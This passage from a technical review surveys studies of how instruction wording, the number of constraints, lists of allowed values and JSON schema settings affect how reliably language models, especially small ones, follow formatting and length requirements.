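IFEval++ measures how often prompt changes cause failures, but not which wordings work best. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares wordings using a test called WISE. The test has 100 short factual requests, such as naming the largest planet, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. It expresses the length requirement in several ways while keeping the request, the number and the checking program the same. Each model answered every prompt three times, and the program counted every word of the output, including any introduction.

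The panel had 13 models, most of them large or hosted and none of them small. Five were versions of open-weight models, two from DeepSeek and one each from Mistral, Qwen and Moonshot (the developer of Kimi). The averages below leave out two Gemini models that gave very short answers however the prompt was worded.

| Wording | Average of 11 models | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Mistral Small | Qwen 3.6 35B | Kimi K2.6 |
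|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% | 55.0% | 24.7% | 26.7% | 34.3% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% | 51.7% | 24.7% | 27.0% | 43.7% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% | 48.7% | 19.7% | 26.7% | 44.3% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% | 35.3% | 9.3% | 24.3% | 21.0% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% | 29.7% | 7.7% | 25.0% | 17.3% |
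| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% | 38.0% | 10.7% | 16.7% | 6.0% |

Replacing the positive instruction with a plain prohibition lowered compliance by 10 points on average, and the worst "avoid" wording lowered it by 21. Mistral Small succeeded about a third as often when the instruction began "Do not use", while Qwen 3.6 barely changed. Kimi did better with two of the negative wordings than with the positive one.

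A second experiment added four more wordings based on avoidance or exclusion. All four scored lower than the positive instruction, which scored 49.2% this time. The lowest, "Use no word count except N", scored 18.7%, and 9.3% of the responses to it were empty or one or two words long, compared with 0.5% for the positive instruction.

The worse wordings score lower even though their meaning is clear to people. Five people judged whether each instruction required exactly N words, and they agreed unanimously about "Answer using exactly N words" and "Your answer should have no length other than N words". The second wording still scored 12 points lower than the first.

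### Length and position within the sentence

Negative instructions also tend to be longer and often put the number at the end. To separate these effects, Zhan and colleagues tested nine of the models on three positive wordings and the worst "avoid" wording from the first experiment.

| Wording | Average of 9 models | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek Chat | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% | 59.3% | 49.3% | 26.3% |
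| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% | 58.7% | 34.3% | 22.7% |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% | 46.0% | 16.0% | 15.3% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% | 28.7% | 26.3% | 11.3% |

Moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered compliance from 54.9% to 36.7%, almost as much as the "avoid" wording did. For DeepSeek Chat, moving the number lowered compliance more than the "avoid" wording. So the word "avoid" may account for only a small part of the drop in the first experiment, where the number also came last.

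Another possible explanation is that the phrase "exactly N words" itself improves compliance, though Zhan and colleagues did not test this separately. In the first two experiments, the three wordings that contain the phrase scored between 47% and 50%, even though two of them are negative. All the wordings without it scored 41% or less. The third experiment fits this pattern, since the long positive sentence kept the phrase and lost 7 points, while the one that ended in "exactly N" lost 18. The phrase is probably common in training data, and an unusual paraphrase may be harder for models to follow even if its meaning is clear.

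These percentages are less precise for single models than for the averages. With the same standard instruction, DeepSeek Chat scored 36.3% in the first experiment and 49.3% in the third, so comparisons are safer within an experiment than across experiments.

Zhan and colleagues also tested two related requirements on six hosted models. When the answer had to contain a given keyword exactly once, compliance fell from 77% with positive wording to 55% with a prohibition and 44% with "avoid". Most of the additional failures left the keyword out, as if the prompt had banned it. Mistral Small's compliance fell from 62% to 8%. Wording had less effect on the looser requirement that the answer be 8 to 12 words long, where compliance was 89%, 86% and 81% respectively.

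### Wording a JSON requirement

The results for counts seem to support the common advice to tell a model what to do instead of what not to do. But Zhan and colleagues got the opposite result when they required a JSON object with a given set of keys and no other text. The columns give the share of outputs that met the requirement.

| Model | Positive | Prohibition | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 70.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
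| Mistral Small | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.0% | 28.7% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (each) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

Nearly all of the failures were outputs that a parser could not read, and very few had wrong keys. In the examples Zhan and colleagues print, the cause is a markdown code fence around an otherwise correct object. GPT-4o mini put its answer to a question about *Hamlet* in a code fence when the instruction was phrased positively, but returned the object alone when the instruction said "avoid".

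The average is misleading because almost all of the improvement comes from GPT-4o mini. Without that model, "avoid" scores 13.7% and positive wording 14.3%. Of the two open-weight models, DeepSeek Chat did best with positive wording, and Mistral Small failed almost every time with all three wordings. The experiment shows that positive wording is not always better for JSON and that none of the three wordings solves the problem for some models, but it does not establish that negative wording is better.

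The difference may arise because models fail at the two tasks in different ways. To write exactly eight words, a model needs a target, which "Answer using exactly eight words" states directly. Models add code fences by default, so an instruction that mentions what to leave out may address that fault more directly.

These results give developers of small models at most a starting point, which is to state a count positively, early and in a familiar phrase. For other constraints, including lists of allowed values, which WISE did not cover, developers can compare a few wordings on the model they plan to use. The comparison needs a fairly large sample. If compliance is near 50%, detecting a difference of 10 percentage points with reasonable confidence takes roughly 400 independent messages for each wording. A developer who tries two wordings on 20 messages each will often pick the worse one.

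How models rank also depends on the wording. When Zhan and colleagues switched from the positive instruction to "Use no word count except N", the winner changed in 24% of the model pairs that had a clear winner under both wordings. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first to fifth. It makes sense to write the prompt for the chosen model and to test it again after changing models.

### Adding constraints

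Most production prompts grow because developers add requirements. Harada and colleagues showed that compliance falls steeply as simple writing instructions accumulate, and Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MulDimIF*, found a similar decline with more varied constraints. Their 1,200 test prompts draw on four types of constraint (content, format, language and length), with one or two constraints for each type a prompt uses. The researchers removed conflicting combinations.

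| Share of responses that met all constraints | 1 type (1–2 constraints) | 2 types (2–4) | 3 types (3–6) | 4 types (4–8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 60% | 40% | 18% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 88% | 60% | 46% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 87% | 68% | 53% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (large, hosted) | 83% | 72% | 61% | 55% |

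Across all 18 models, average compliance fell from 81% with one constraint type to 37% with four. Qwen3-8B was slightly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one type but about 20 points behind with four. A small model can therefore look as good as a large one in a trial with a single constraint, yet do much worse on the full prompt.

Reasoning made no difference to Qwen3-8B with one type of constraint but added 5 to 8 points with more than one. But the distilled DeepSeek model, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained to reason, did no better overall than the ordinary Llama model.

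The decline depends on which types of constraint a prompt includes as well as how many. Llama 3.1 8B met 44% of language constraints, 50% of length constraints, 65% of format constraints and 80% of content constraints. Multiplying these rates gives 11%, close to its actual 12% on prompts with all four types. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the same calculation gives 35%, against an actual 31%. Removing the constraint that fails most often would therefore help much more than removing one that the model nearly always meets.

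In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, three of them small, on 4,000 prompts for marketing emails, reviews and similar texts. Each prompt contained up to 20 constraints from a pool of 21. Code checked some of the constraints, and a judge model checked the rest. With up to about six constraints, Qwen3 8B had the highest average compliance. Between 7 and 15, the results rose and fell irregularly, depending on which constraints a prompt contained. Above 15, compliance dropped for nearly all models, with larger drops for Qwen3 8B and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 8B.

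Purpura and colleagues report the average share of constraints met, not the share of responses that met every constraint. Llama 3.1 8B met each constraint 92% of the time on average, but multiplying its rates for all 21 constraints gives a 16% chance of meeting them all.

Some of the constraints also conflict with each other, unlike those in the tests by Harada and Ye and their colleagues. For example, one requires the output to be a JSON object, and another requires it to begin with a marker. Qwen3 8B tended to break one when it followed the other. Large prompts from this pool will often contain such pairs, so part of the drop above 15 constraints may come from these conflicts rather than a limit on how many constraints a model can follow. Long production prompts can have the same problem if several people have added to them over time.

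IFScale, a benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025), uses only one type of constraint. According to Dong and colleagues, models must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given keywords, so only the number of constraints changes. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) similarly extends IFEval's queries to ten instructions each.

### How the constraints are presented

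The layout of the constraints may also matter. Ye and colleagues listed the constraints separately in a third of their prompts, wrote them into the text in another third, and added three worked examples to the rest.

| Share of responses that met all constraints | With examples | As a list | Woven into the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 42% | 28% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 36% | 32% |
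| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 63% | 55% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 68% | 61% | 54% |

All the small models did best with examples. Of the 18 models, 15 did better with lists than with constraints woven into the text, but the evidence for lists is weaker than this suggests. Every model answered the same set of prompts, and the prompts differed between the three groups, so the woven group may have been harder. A test like WISE, with the same constraints in each layout, would settle whether lists work better. Until then, a list is a sensible default, since it also makes missing or conflicting constraints easier for people to spot.

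The effect of constraint order varied by model. In the tests by Purpura and colleagues, the Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the beginning of the list more reliably than those near the end, while Mixtral, Claude and Gemini followed the later ones more reliably. For a small Llama, Qwen3 or DeepSeek model, the most important constraint should probably come first. Dong and colleagues cite a study by Zeng and colleagues (2025) in which models often did better when the hardest constraints came first.

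Compliance falls further when instructions are very long. *AGENTIF* (2025) tests models on instructions for AI agents that average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly, and the paper recommends splitting such tasks into parts with shorter instructions. In the council example, one prompt could extract the street and another could classify the problem, but each message would then need two calls to the model.

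Adding constraints seems to reduce compliance more than performance on the underlying task. Harada and colleagues gave models 500 Python programming problems with one to six style rules, such as a maximum line length. As they added rules, the share of programs that followed all of them fell, but the share that passed the problem's tests stayed fairly stable. A developer who checks only whether the answers are right could miss the drop in compliance.

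Researchers can estimate this decline without testing every combination of constraints. Harada and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting success rates, to results for prompts with one to nine writing instructions. The regression used only the number of instructions and predicted the success rate for ten with an average error of 3 percentage points. About 500 test responses were enough for a useful estimate.

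## Staying inside a list of allowed values

When a prompt lists the values that a field may take, a model can still invent a value or choose the wrong one from the list. A program can detect only the first of these failures. Martella, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge*, counted the two failures separately for 26 open-weight models, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

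### Sorting sensor records

Cities collect data from devices whose makers use different names for the same thing, such as `temperature` and `ambientTemp`. Smart Data Models, a public collection of standard record formats, gives such data a common vocabulary. Each format has a name, such as WeatherObserved, and belongs to a subject, such as Weather. Martella and colleagues took 228 example records from the collection and asked each language model to name each record's subject and format.

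The prompt contains the record and a list of roughly 200 formats, grouped by subject. The instruction to stay within the list appears in five places. If nothing on the list fits, the model should enter "NA" for both subject and format. The prompt ends with two sample answers, one with the subject WasteManagement and the format WasteContainer, and one with "NA" for both.

The software ran in JSON mode throughout, which blocks tokens that would break JSON syntax but does not restrict the values. The results therefore measure how well a prompt keeps values inside a list, not how often these models would return valid JSON from the prompt alone. Some models failed even with JSON mode, and Phi-3.5 3.8B gave no usable answer for 190 records.

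Each answer fell into one of six classes. The examples below are invented, for a record whose correct answer is Weather and WeatherObserved.

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output failure | No usable answer | Text that a parser cannot read |
| Wrong format only | The subject is right | Weather, WeatherForecast |
| Wrong subject only | The format is right | Transportation, WeatherObserved |
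| Invented value | Both fields are wrong, and at least one value is not on the list | ClimateData, WeatherReport |
| Listed but wrong | Both fields are wrong, but both values are on the list | WasteManagement, WasteContainer |
| Correct | Both fields match exactly | Weather, WeatherObserved |

Thirty of the 228 records belong to subjects missing from the list. A model that followed the prompt would answer "NA" for these, but the scoring program would mark that wrong because it compares every answer with the record's real subject and format. For most models, the six counts add up to 198, which suggests that the counts exclude these 30 records. The paper still calculates its percentages out of 228, so the counts are a safer guide, although they don't show how often models correctly answered "NA".

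### Invented values

The next table gives the counts for nine of the models. Each row adds up to 198, and none of these models had any output failures.

| Model | Invented value | Listed but wrong | One field right | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 124 | 1 | 68 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 118 | 54 | 20 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0 | 186 | 9 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 | 140 | 23 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36 | 19 | 48 | 95 |
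| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 | 11 | 80 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 2 | 11 | 15 | 170 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 25 | 28 | 141 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0 | 3 | 7 | 188 |

The two smallest models in the table invented values for well over half of the records, despite the repeated instruction. The study didn't test a prompt that gave the instruction only once, so it can't show whether repeating it helped.

In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder families, larger models invented fewer values. Qwen2.5-Coder's count fell from 118 at 0.5 billion parameters to 33 at 1.5 billion and 2 at 3 billion. But Llama 3.2's count rose from 25 at 1 billion to 54 at 3 billion. Size is also a poor predictor across families. Orca Mini 3B invented values for 103 records and Phi-4-mini 3.8B for 73, while Qwen3 4B Instruct invented none.

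These counts miss some invented values, because an invented value is not counted when the other field is right. Llama 3.2 3B gave the right format but the wrong subject for 72 records, and some of those subjects may also be invented.

The counts also include some answers that are not really inventions. Across all models, 117 answers, less than a tenth of those counted as invented, had the right two values in the wrong fields, with the format's name as the subject and the subject as the format. If the researchers applied their definition literally, they also counted "NA" as invented when a record had a correct option.

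Scoring was strict about spelling, so `weatherobserved` would not match `WeatherObserved`. This may have affected the formats for bike-sharing data, which have names like `system_hours`. Models got only 1.9% of these records right, possibly because they rewrote the names in the style of the rest of the list. A developer can recover answers like these by ignoring capitals, spaces and underscores when looking up a value, as long as no two allowed values become identical.

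### One answer for every record

Gemma 3 1B invented as few values as Qwen3 4B Instruct but got only 3 records right, because it gave nearly every record the same answer, WasteManagement and WasteContainer. The even smaller Gemma 3 270M did this too, and 180 of its answers were on the list of allowed values but wrong.

A program that always returned this pair would have done about as well as Gemma 3 1B. Two of the test's eight waste-management records are probably containers, so the program would get those two fully right and only the subject right for the other six. Gemma 3 1B got three records fully right and only the subject right for six.

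Martella and colleagues describe this as a bias in the Gemma 3 family. But the pair is also the sample answer in the prompt, so a simpler explanation is that the models copied it. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B also repeated one answer, and 159 of its answers were allowed values but wrong.

Ye and colleagues found that small models followed constraints better when the prompt included three worked examples. A single example with a real value may make a very small model follow them less well, because it gives the model an allowed answer to copy. A developer could test whether a placeholder in the sample answer, or several examples with different values, works better.

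Restricting the decoder to the listed values would prevent invented values, but the model could still overuse one of the allowed ones. The easiest way to detect this is to count how often each value appears in a batch. If 190 of 200 residents' messages are labelled `pothole`, the council should check the model's labelling before concluding that nearly all the messages are about potholes.

### The same task without the list

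Martella and colleagues also ran a version of the task with no list, in which the prompt asked for the name of the format and three synonyms. The table shows how often models named the right format in each condition, rounded to the nearest 10%.

| Model | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 80% | 80% |
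| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 80% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60% | 20% |
| Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 40% | 0% |

Of the 26 models, 14 did better without the list, 7 did worse and 5 scored the same. This is surprising, because the list contains the exact spelling of nearly every right answer, and without it a model has to produce a name like WeatherObserved on its own.

The scores without the list are imprecise because they come from only ten records per model. Eight right answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 97%, so most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. The difference for Gemma 3 1B is too large to be due to chance, unless the ten records were unusually easy.

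The researchers suggest that a long list makes the task harder for some models, and that Gemma 3 1B understands the formats well but has trouble matching them to a list. The results are also consistent with other explanations, because the prompts differ in more than the list:

- The prompt with the list has a real pair as its sample answer. The other prompt has placeholders such as "PrimaryIdentifiedName", which a model is less likely to copy as an answer.
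- The prompt with the list asks for a subject as well as a format, so a model can put the right name in the wrong field.
- The prompt with the list may have been too long. The models could process 2,048 tokens at a time, and the template has three places for the list. If the software filled in all three, the list alone probably took up more than that, and part of the prompt would have been lost. Qwen3 4B Instruct still got 188 records fully right, so enough of the prompt must have remained for that model.

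Copying the sample answer most likely explains Gemma 3 1B's result, because the copied pair appears in its answers. Copying does not explain Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B's low score, since that model mostly invented values when it had the list. To separate these causes, a researcher could run both conditions on the same records, use placeholders in both sample answers, and try lists of 10, 50 and 200 formats.

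Until someone runs such a test, the study does not support leaving out the list as a general rule. Without a list, the model has no information about which of several reasonable names the receiving program accepts.

### Word matching did about as well

The right answer often appears in the record itself. For example, a weather record may contain the text `type:WeatherObserved`. Martella and colleagues therefore also tried TF-IDF, a method that uses no language model. It represents each text by its words, giving more weight to rare ones, and picks the list entry most similar to the record.

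Word matching chose the correct format for 81.6% of the 228 records, compared with 80% for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, which the paper presents as the best language model. Qwen3 4B Instruct had a small lead, with at least 192 records correct (84%), but the paper's rounding of the models' scores hides it. Word matching took 0.12 milliseconds per record on an ordinary processor, about 2,600 times faster than Qwen2.5-Coder 3B on a powerful graphics card. Its output is also always an allowed value, because it only returns entries from the list.

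The success of word matching shows that a model can name the right format by copying a word from the record. Gemma 3 1B's score of 80% without the list is therefore weak evidence that it understands the formats.

Word matching would do much worse where the text and the label use different words. A resident's message that "the lamp is out again" shares no word with `streetlight`, and a language model is worth using in such cases. Comparing texts by meaning with a small neural network did not help with the sensor records. It identified the right format for only 43.4% of them, because the exact words were the best clue.

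### Lists of other lengths

*Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about the effect of list length, because it keeps the prompt the same and changes only the number of options. The study tested 33 models on 437 short clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese. For each expression, a search engine supplied a ranked list of 10 to 200 results, each with a code, and the model had to choose one code or return an empty answer.

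Most of the models almost always chose a code from the list. Those below 3 billion parameters had the most trouble following the answer format and avoiding invented codes. The table gives F1 scores for the five small models. F1 combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds, and 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | 10 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
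| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Going from 10 to 100 options made a large difference to only one of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B. With 100 options it usually gave no usable answer, but when it did give a code, the code was right about as often (61%) as with 10 options (56%). The other models' results make it less likely that list length alone explains the poor scores on the sensor records, although the two tasks are quite different.

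Llama 3.2 1B failed because it followed the answer format in only 1.5% of its responses. In one case it chose the right code but put it inside the opening tag instead of between the tags. This test did not use JSON mode, which may explain why the model failed on format here but mainly made wrong choices from the list on the sensor records.

The simplest method, always taking the first search result, scored 0.80, and none of the five small models beat it. As with the sensor records, a developer should try a simple method before using a small model to choose from a list.

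The same model, Llama 3.2 1B, did much better on the fact-checking test in *NumPert* (2025), where it never gave an invalid answer. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 37 text-labelling tasks from social science. Most of the tasks had only two or three categories, but some models still gave invalid answers. The larger models followed the instructions substantially better.

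How software formats the prompt also matters. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested models on sorting security threats into six categories. Smaller models gave invalid answers more often, and so did models prompted without the chat template (the markers that separate instructions from messages). Some models answered with the name of an interface or a description of the threat instead of a category.

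Large models also sometimes give values outside the allowed list. In *TRACER* (2026), the large hosted model Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted requests into 150 categories and produced seven labels outside that set, including the plausible `pause_music`. Models make a similar error when they try to use a software tool that does not exist. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten hosted models and found that one with 675 billion parameters did no better than one with 7 to 8 billion.

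### After fine-tuning

A developer can also train a model on a fixed set of labels, which is called fine-tuning. *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (Kasliwal and Singh, 2026) describes how the online marketplace eBay did this for messages between buyers and sellers. The researchers trained three small models on about 135,000 messages that GPT-4o, a large hosted model, had labelled from a set of 112 topics, with several allowed per message. They then counted how often each model produced a label outside the set.

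| Model size | Messages with an outside label, of 39,172 | Share | Different outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 42 | 0.11% | 22 |
| 4 billion | 54 | 0.14% | 17 |
| 8 billion | 100 | 0.26% | 29 |

These rates are far below those of the smallest models in the sensor test. The tasks differ too much to credit the whole gap to fine-tuning, and Qwen3 4B Instruct invented no values even though it had no training on the sensor formats. But the results show that a model with 1 billion parameters can stay within a list of 112 labels almost all the time.

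The 8-billion-parameter model gave values outside the allowed list more than twice as often as the smallest model. This is weak evidence that larger models have more trouble staying inside the list, because the counts are low and the failures are not independent. Each test message came with the earlier messages in its conversation, so the same text could cause several failures.

Most of the labels outside the allowed set were plausible, such as `shipping-issue` and `return-issue`. They combine words that suit the subject, and a person might not notice that they aren't allowed.

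Labels were often wrong even when they stayed within the set. The 8-billion-parameter model had an average F1 score of 0.54 across the topics, measured against GPT-4o's labels, so it made many more wrong or missing choices than invented ones.

In eBay's live system, software takes common labels that are not on the allowed list and either replaces them with the allowed label closest in meaning or discards them. Martella and colleagues suggest a similar method for sensor records, in which the model answers freely and simple rules then check its answer against the list.

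Replacing a label is reasonable when the meaning is clear, as when "broken lamp" becomes `streetlight`. But it can also hide an error that a program would otherwise detect. If a model invents "road damage" for a fallen tree, the closest allowed value may be `pothole`, and the new record will pass every check. Discarding the label avoids this but leaves the message without a topic. A developer who replaces labels should store the model's original answer next to the new one, so that someone can review the replacements and add a missing value to the list if the same invented label keeps appearing.

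## Producing the requested keys and nothing else

A record whose values all come from the allowed lists is still useless if the receiving program cannot read it or find the keys it expects. Software checks a record in stages, starting with whether the text parses, and a failure at one stage can hide failures at later ones.

### The layers of a record

Suppose the town council adds two fields to its record, a `lamp_number` that must be a whole number and a `summary` of at most 40 characters. The table gives invented examples of failures for each layer.

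| Layer | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Surrounding text | A code fence, or "Here is the record:" |
| Syntax | A missing comma between two fields |
| Keys | `urgency` added, `street` missing, or `reportedBefore` instead of `reported_before` |
| Types | `"lamp_number": "42"`, which is text instead of a number |
| Limits on values | A summary of 55 characters |
| Content | `pothole` for a broken lamp |

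Models differ in how they fail. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026) describes a small test in which several open-weight models had to return doctors' notes as JSON and nothing else. The DeepSeek and Phi models consistently added a code fence, Llama 3.2 left out several commas in two responses, and Mistral returned the right format every time. Missing commas are harder to repair than a code fence because software has to guess where they belong.

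Wrong keys are harder to interpret. To build *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset about an industrial coating process, researchers used a language model to extract experiments from articles. Some of the records parsed but had missing or unexpected keys. A missing key could mean the article did not give the information or the model overlooked it. An unexpected key could hold irrelevant information, or the right information under the wrong name. The researchers corrected some misnamed keys automatically by matching them to the most similar allowed name.

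Oliveira handled translated keys by ignoring their names and identifying each field by its value. In the word game, a list of strings had to be the hints and a short string had to be the word. About 15–20% of the usable records from Qwen3 0.6B needed this method. It works only if each field has a distinct kind of value, so it would not help with the council's original record, whose three values are all strings.

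### Why extra keys often pass

A validator, the software that compares a parsed record with a schema, may accept keys that the prompt ruled out. By default, JSON Schema's *object* reference page explains, extra keys are valid and the listed keys are optional, so even an empty object passes. A developer has to close the list explicitly, as the last two settings in this schema do:

```
{
  "type": "object",
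  "properties": {
    "street": {"type": "string"},
    "problem": {"enum": ["pothole", "streetlight", "rubbish", "other"]},
    "reported_before": {"enum": ["yes", "no"]}
  },
  "required": ["street", "problem", "reported_before"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Without these settings, a record with `reportedBefore` would pass, because the misspelled key would count as a permitted extra and the correct one would be optional. With only `required`, the validator would reject that record but still accept one with all three keys plus `phone`.

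Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, is lenient in a similar way. According to Pydantic's *Configuration* page, the library ignores extra keys unless the developer sets `extra` to `"forbid"`. It also converts values to the right type where it can, so a lamp number of `"42"` becomes 42 without an error. These defaults are convenient in a running system, but they inflate a compliance figure if the prompt demanded exact keys and types.

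### What a code fence can hide

A parser cannot check keys or lengths in text it cannot read. If a record has both a code fence and an overlong summary, the parser reports only that the text is not valid JSON. A developer who sees this message may think that removing the fence would fix the record.

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) measured how often that conclusion is wrong. The study covers 3,997 attempts by nine hosted, closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its failure rates don't show how often small models fail. Each model answered general-knowledge or finance questions in three steps, with a different record for each step. The prompt contained the schema and prohibited code fences, but the study did not use constrained decoding to enforce the schema. Pydantic checked the output, and 1,126 attempts failed.

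| Main fault recorded | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Length outside the limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Text does not match the required pattern | 126 | 11.2% |
| The schema itself returned instead of a record | 38 | 3.4% |
| Other | 18 | 1.6% |

When Verma removed the fences, only 48.0% of the 681 fenced outputs passed. Of the 354 that still failed, 327 broke a length limit, 26 did not match a required pattern and one lacked a required field. Removing the fence was enough for 90% of Claude Sonnet 5's fenced outputs but only 45% of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

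Pydantic compared fields with each other, for example to see whether a stated count matched the length of a list, only after each field had passed its own checks. Verma found no mismatches between fields, but 1,122 of the 1,126 failed attempts never reached this comparison. The study also kept Pydantic's default setting, which doesn't reject extra keys, so some of the records that passed may have contained keys outside the schema.

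Models with similar total failure rates can also fail for different reasons. GPT-4o mini failed in 14% of attempts, mostly by breaking a required pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o each failed in 16%, but Sonnet mostly exceeded length limits, while GPT-4o mostly returned the schema itself. Sonnet's overlong texts exceeded their limits only modestly, so raising the limits in the schema reduced its failures. When Verma checked the same 178 stored outputs against higher limits, failures fell from 28 to 10.

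The wording of an error message can also point to the wrong remedy. One pattern required identifiers to start with a lowercase letter and have at most 31 characters. The validator reported a pattern error both for `888_7th_avenue`, which starts with a digit, and for identifiers that were too long. Allowing a wider set of characters would fix the first fault but not the second, so Verma recommends stating length limits separately.

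Benchmarks lose the same information when they give every malformed output a score of zero. Schubert and Bießmann (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models*, gave zero for extra columns, missing fields or added text in records of university courses. Qwen3 0.6B scored almost zero, even though the software was set to enforce a schema. Its scores barely improved when the researchers left out the two hardest columns, which suggests that malformed output was the main problem. The total score alone could not have shown whether the model had produced malformed output or misread the documents.

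### Plain, emphatic and few-shot prompts

Verma also tried two other prompts on Claude Haiku 4.5. The emphatic prompt began with "CRITICAL", used "MUST" repeatedly and included a warning that the system would reject any response starting with backticks. The few-shot prompt (one with worked examples) added a correct record and the same record in a code fence, labelled as incorrect.

| Share of attempts | Plain | Emphatic | Few-shot |
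|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 1,066 | 189 | 176 |
| Failed | 64.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| Had a code fence | 49.0% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Length recorded as the main fault | 14.4% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
| Broke a length limit, including inside a fence | 37.8% | 30.2% | 36.9% |

About 37% of outputs broke a length limit with either the plain or the few-shot prompt (last row), so the few-shot prompt did not make the model write longer text. The validator recorded more of these faults with the few-shot prompt (fourth row) only because the outputs had fewer fences.

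The failure rates are not a sound basis for ranking the prompts. Verma ran the two new prompts after all the runs with the plain one, far fewer times and without matching the questions, so the questions or the date may account for part of the difference. The rates also include retries, which the model made after receiving an error message. The 2.4-point gap between the emphatic and few-shot prompts could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

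The emphatic and few-shot prompts probably did suppress some fences, although about half of all attempts still failed. With the plain prompt, every first attempt had a fence, in every batch and on both sets of questions. The emphatic prompt's 30 runs included 90 first attempts but produced only about 64 fenced outputs in total, so at least 26 first attempts had no fence. By the same reasoning, at least 45 first attempts with the few-shot prompt had none. Chance or a different mix of questions is unlikely to explain the difference.

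The evidence for small models is weaker. Oliveira estimates that code fences appeared in most early calls but only about 20–30% after the prompt prohibited them, and that words of the wrong length fell from 30–50% of outputs to 10–15% after the prompt included "CRITICAL" and an example of a word that the game would reject. These counts are informal, and the second change combined emphasis with an example, so they do not isolate the effect of emphasis. The effect of emphasis may also vary by model, as the effect of rewording did in Zhan and colleagues' JSON test. *When Correct Isn't Usable* tests AloLab, which automatically improves such prompts, on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

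### What retrying repaired

After each failure, Verma's software sent the validator's error message back to the model and allowed up to three more attempts. This repaired 679 of the 704 records that had failed at first. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for most of them, because all 475 of its first attempts had failed.

On Haiku's second attempt, 240 of the 475 records passed and 165 still had a fence. From the third attempt onward, no output had a fence and every failure was a length violation. In the end, 451 records passed and 24 failed.

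All 24 had broken the same length limit from the first attempt, but the early error messages mentioned only invalid JSON. For 23 of them, the model got one message about the length before it ran out of attempts. Across all models, 32% of retry messages named only the parsing error when the record inside the fence also had another fault. Verma suggests removing the fence before checking the record, so that the first message names the hidden fault, but did not test this. The study also did not include retries without an error message, so it cannot show how much the feedback helped beyond giving the model another try.

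Retries also cost time. A run needed at least three attempts, one for each step, but Haiku used 9.36 for every run it completed.

### LLMStructBench

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, 11 of them small, on turning emails into JSON records. It also tested GPT-4o for comparison.

The 995 emails cover five office tasks: IT support tickets, sick leave, project extensions, conference registrations and equipment loans. A support ticket has five keys, while a loan request has about ten, including a list of items with a type and quantity for each. GPT-4o filled in each record and then wrote an email containing its values, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The emails therefore contain a value for every field, and the test does not cover missing information.

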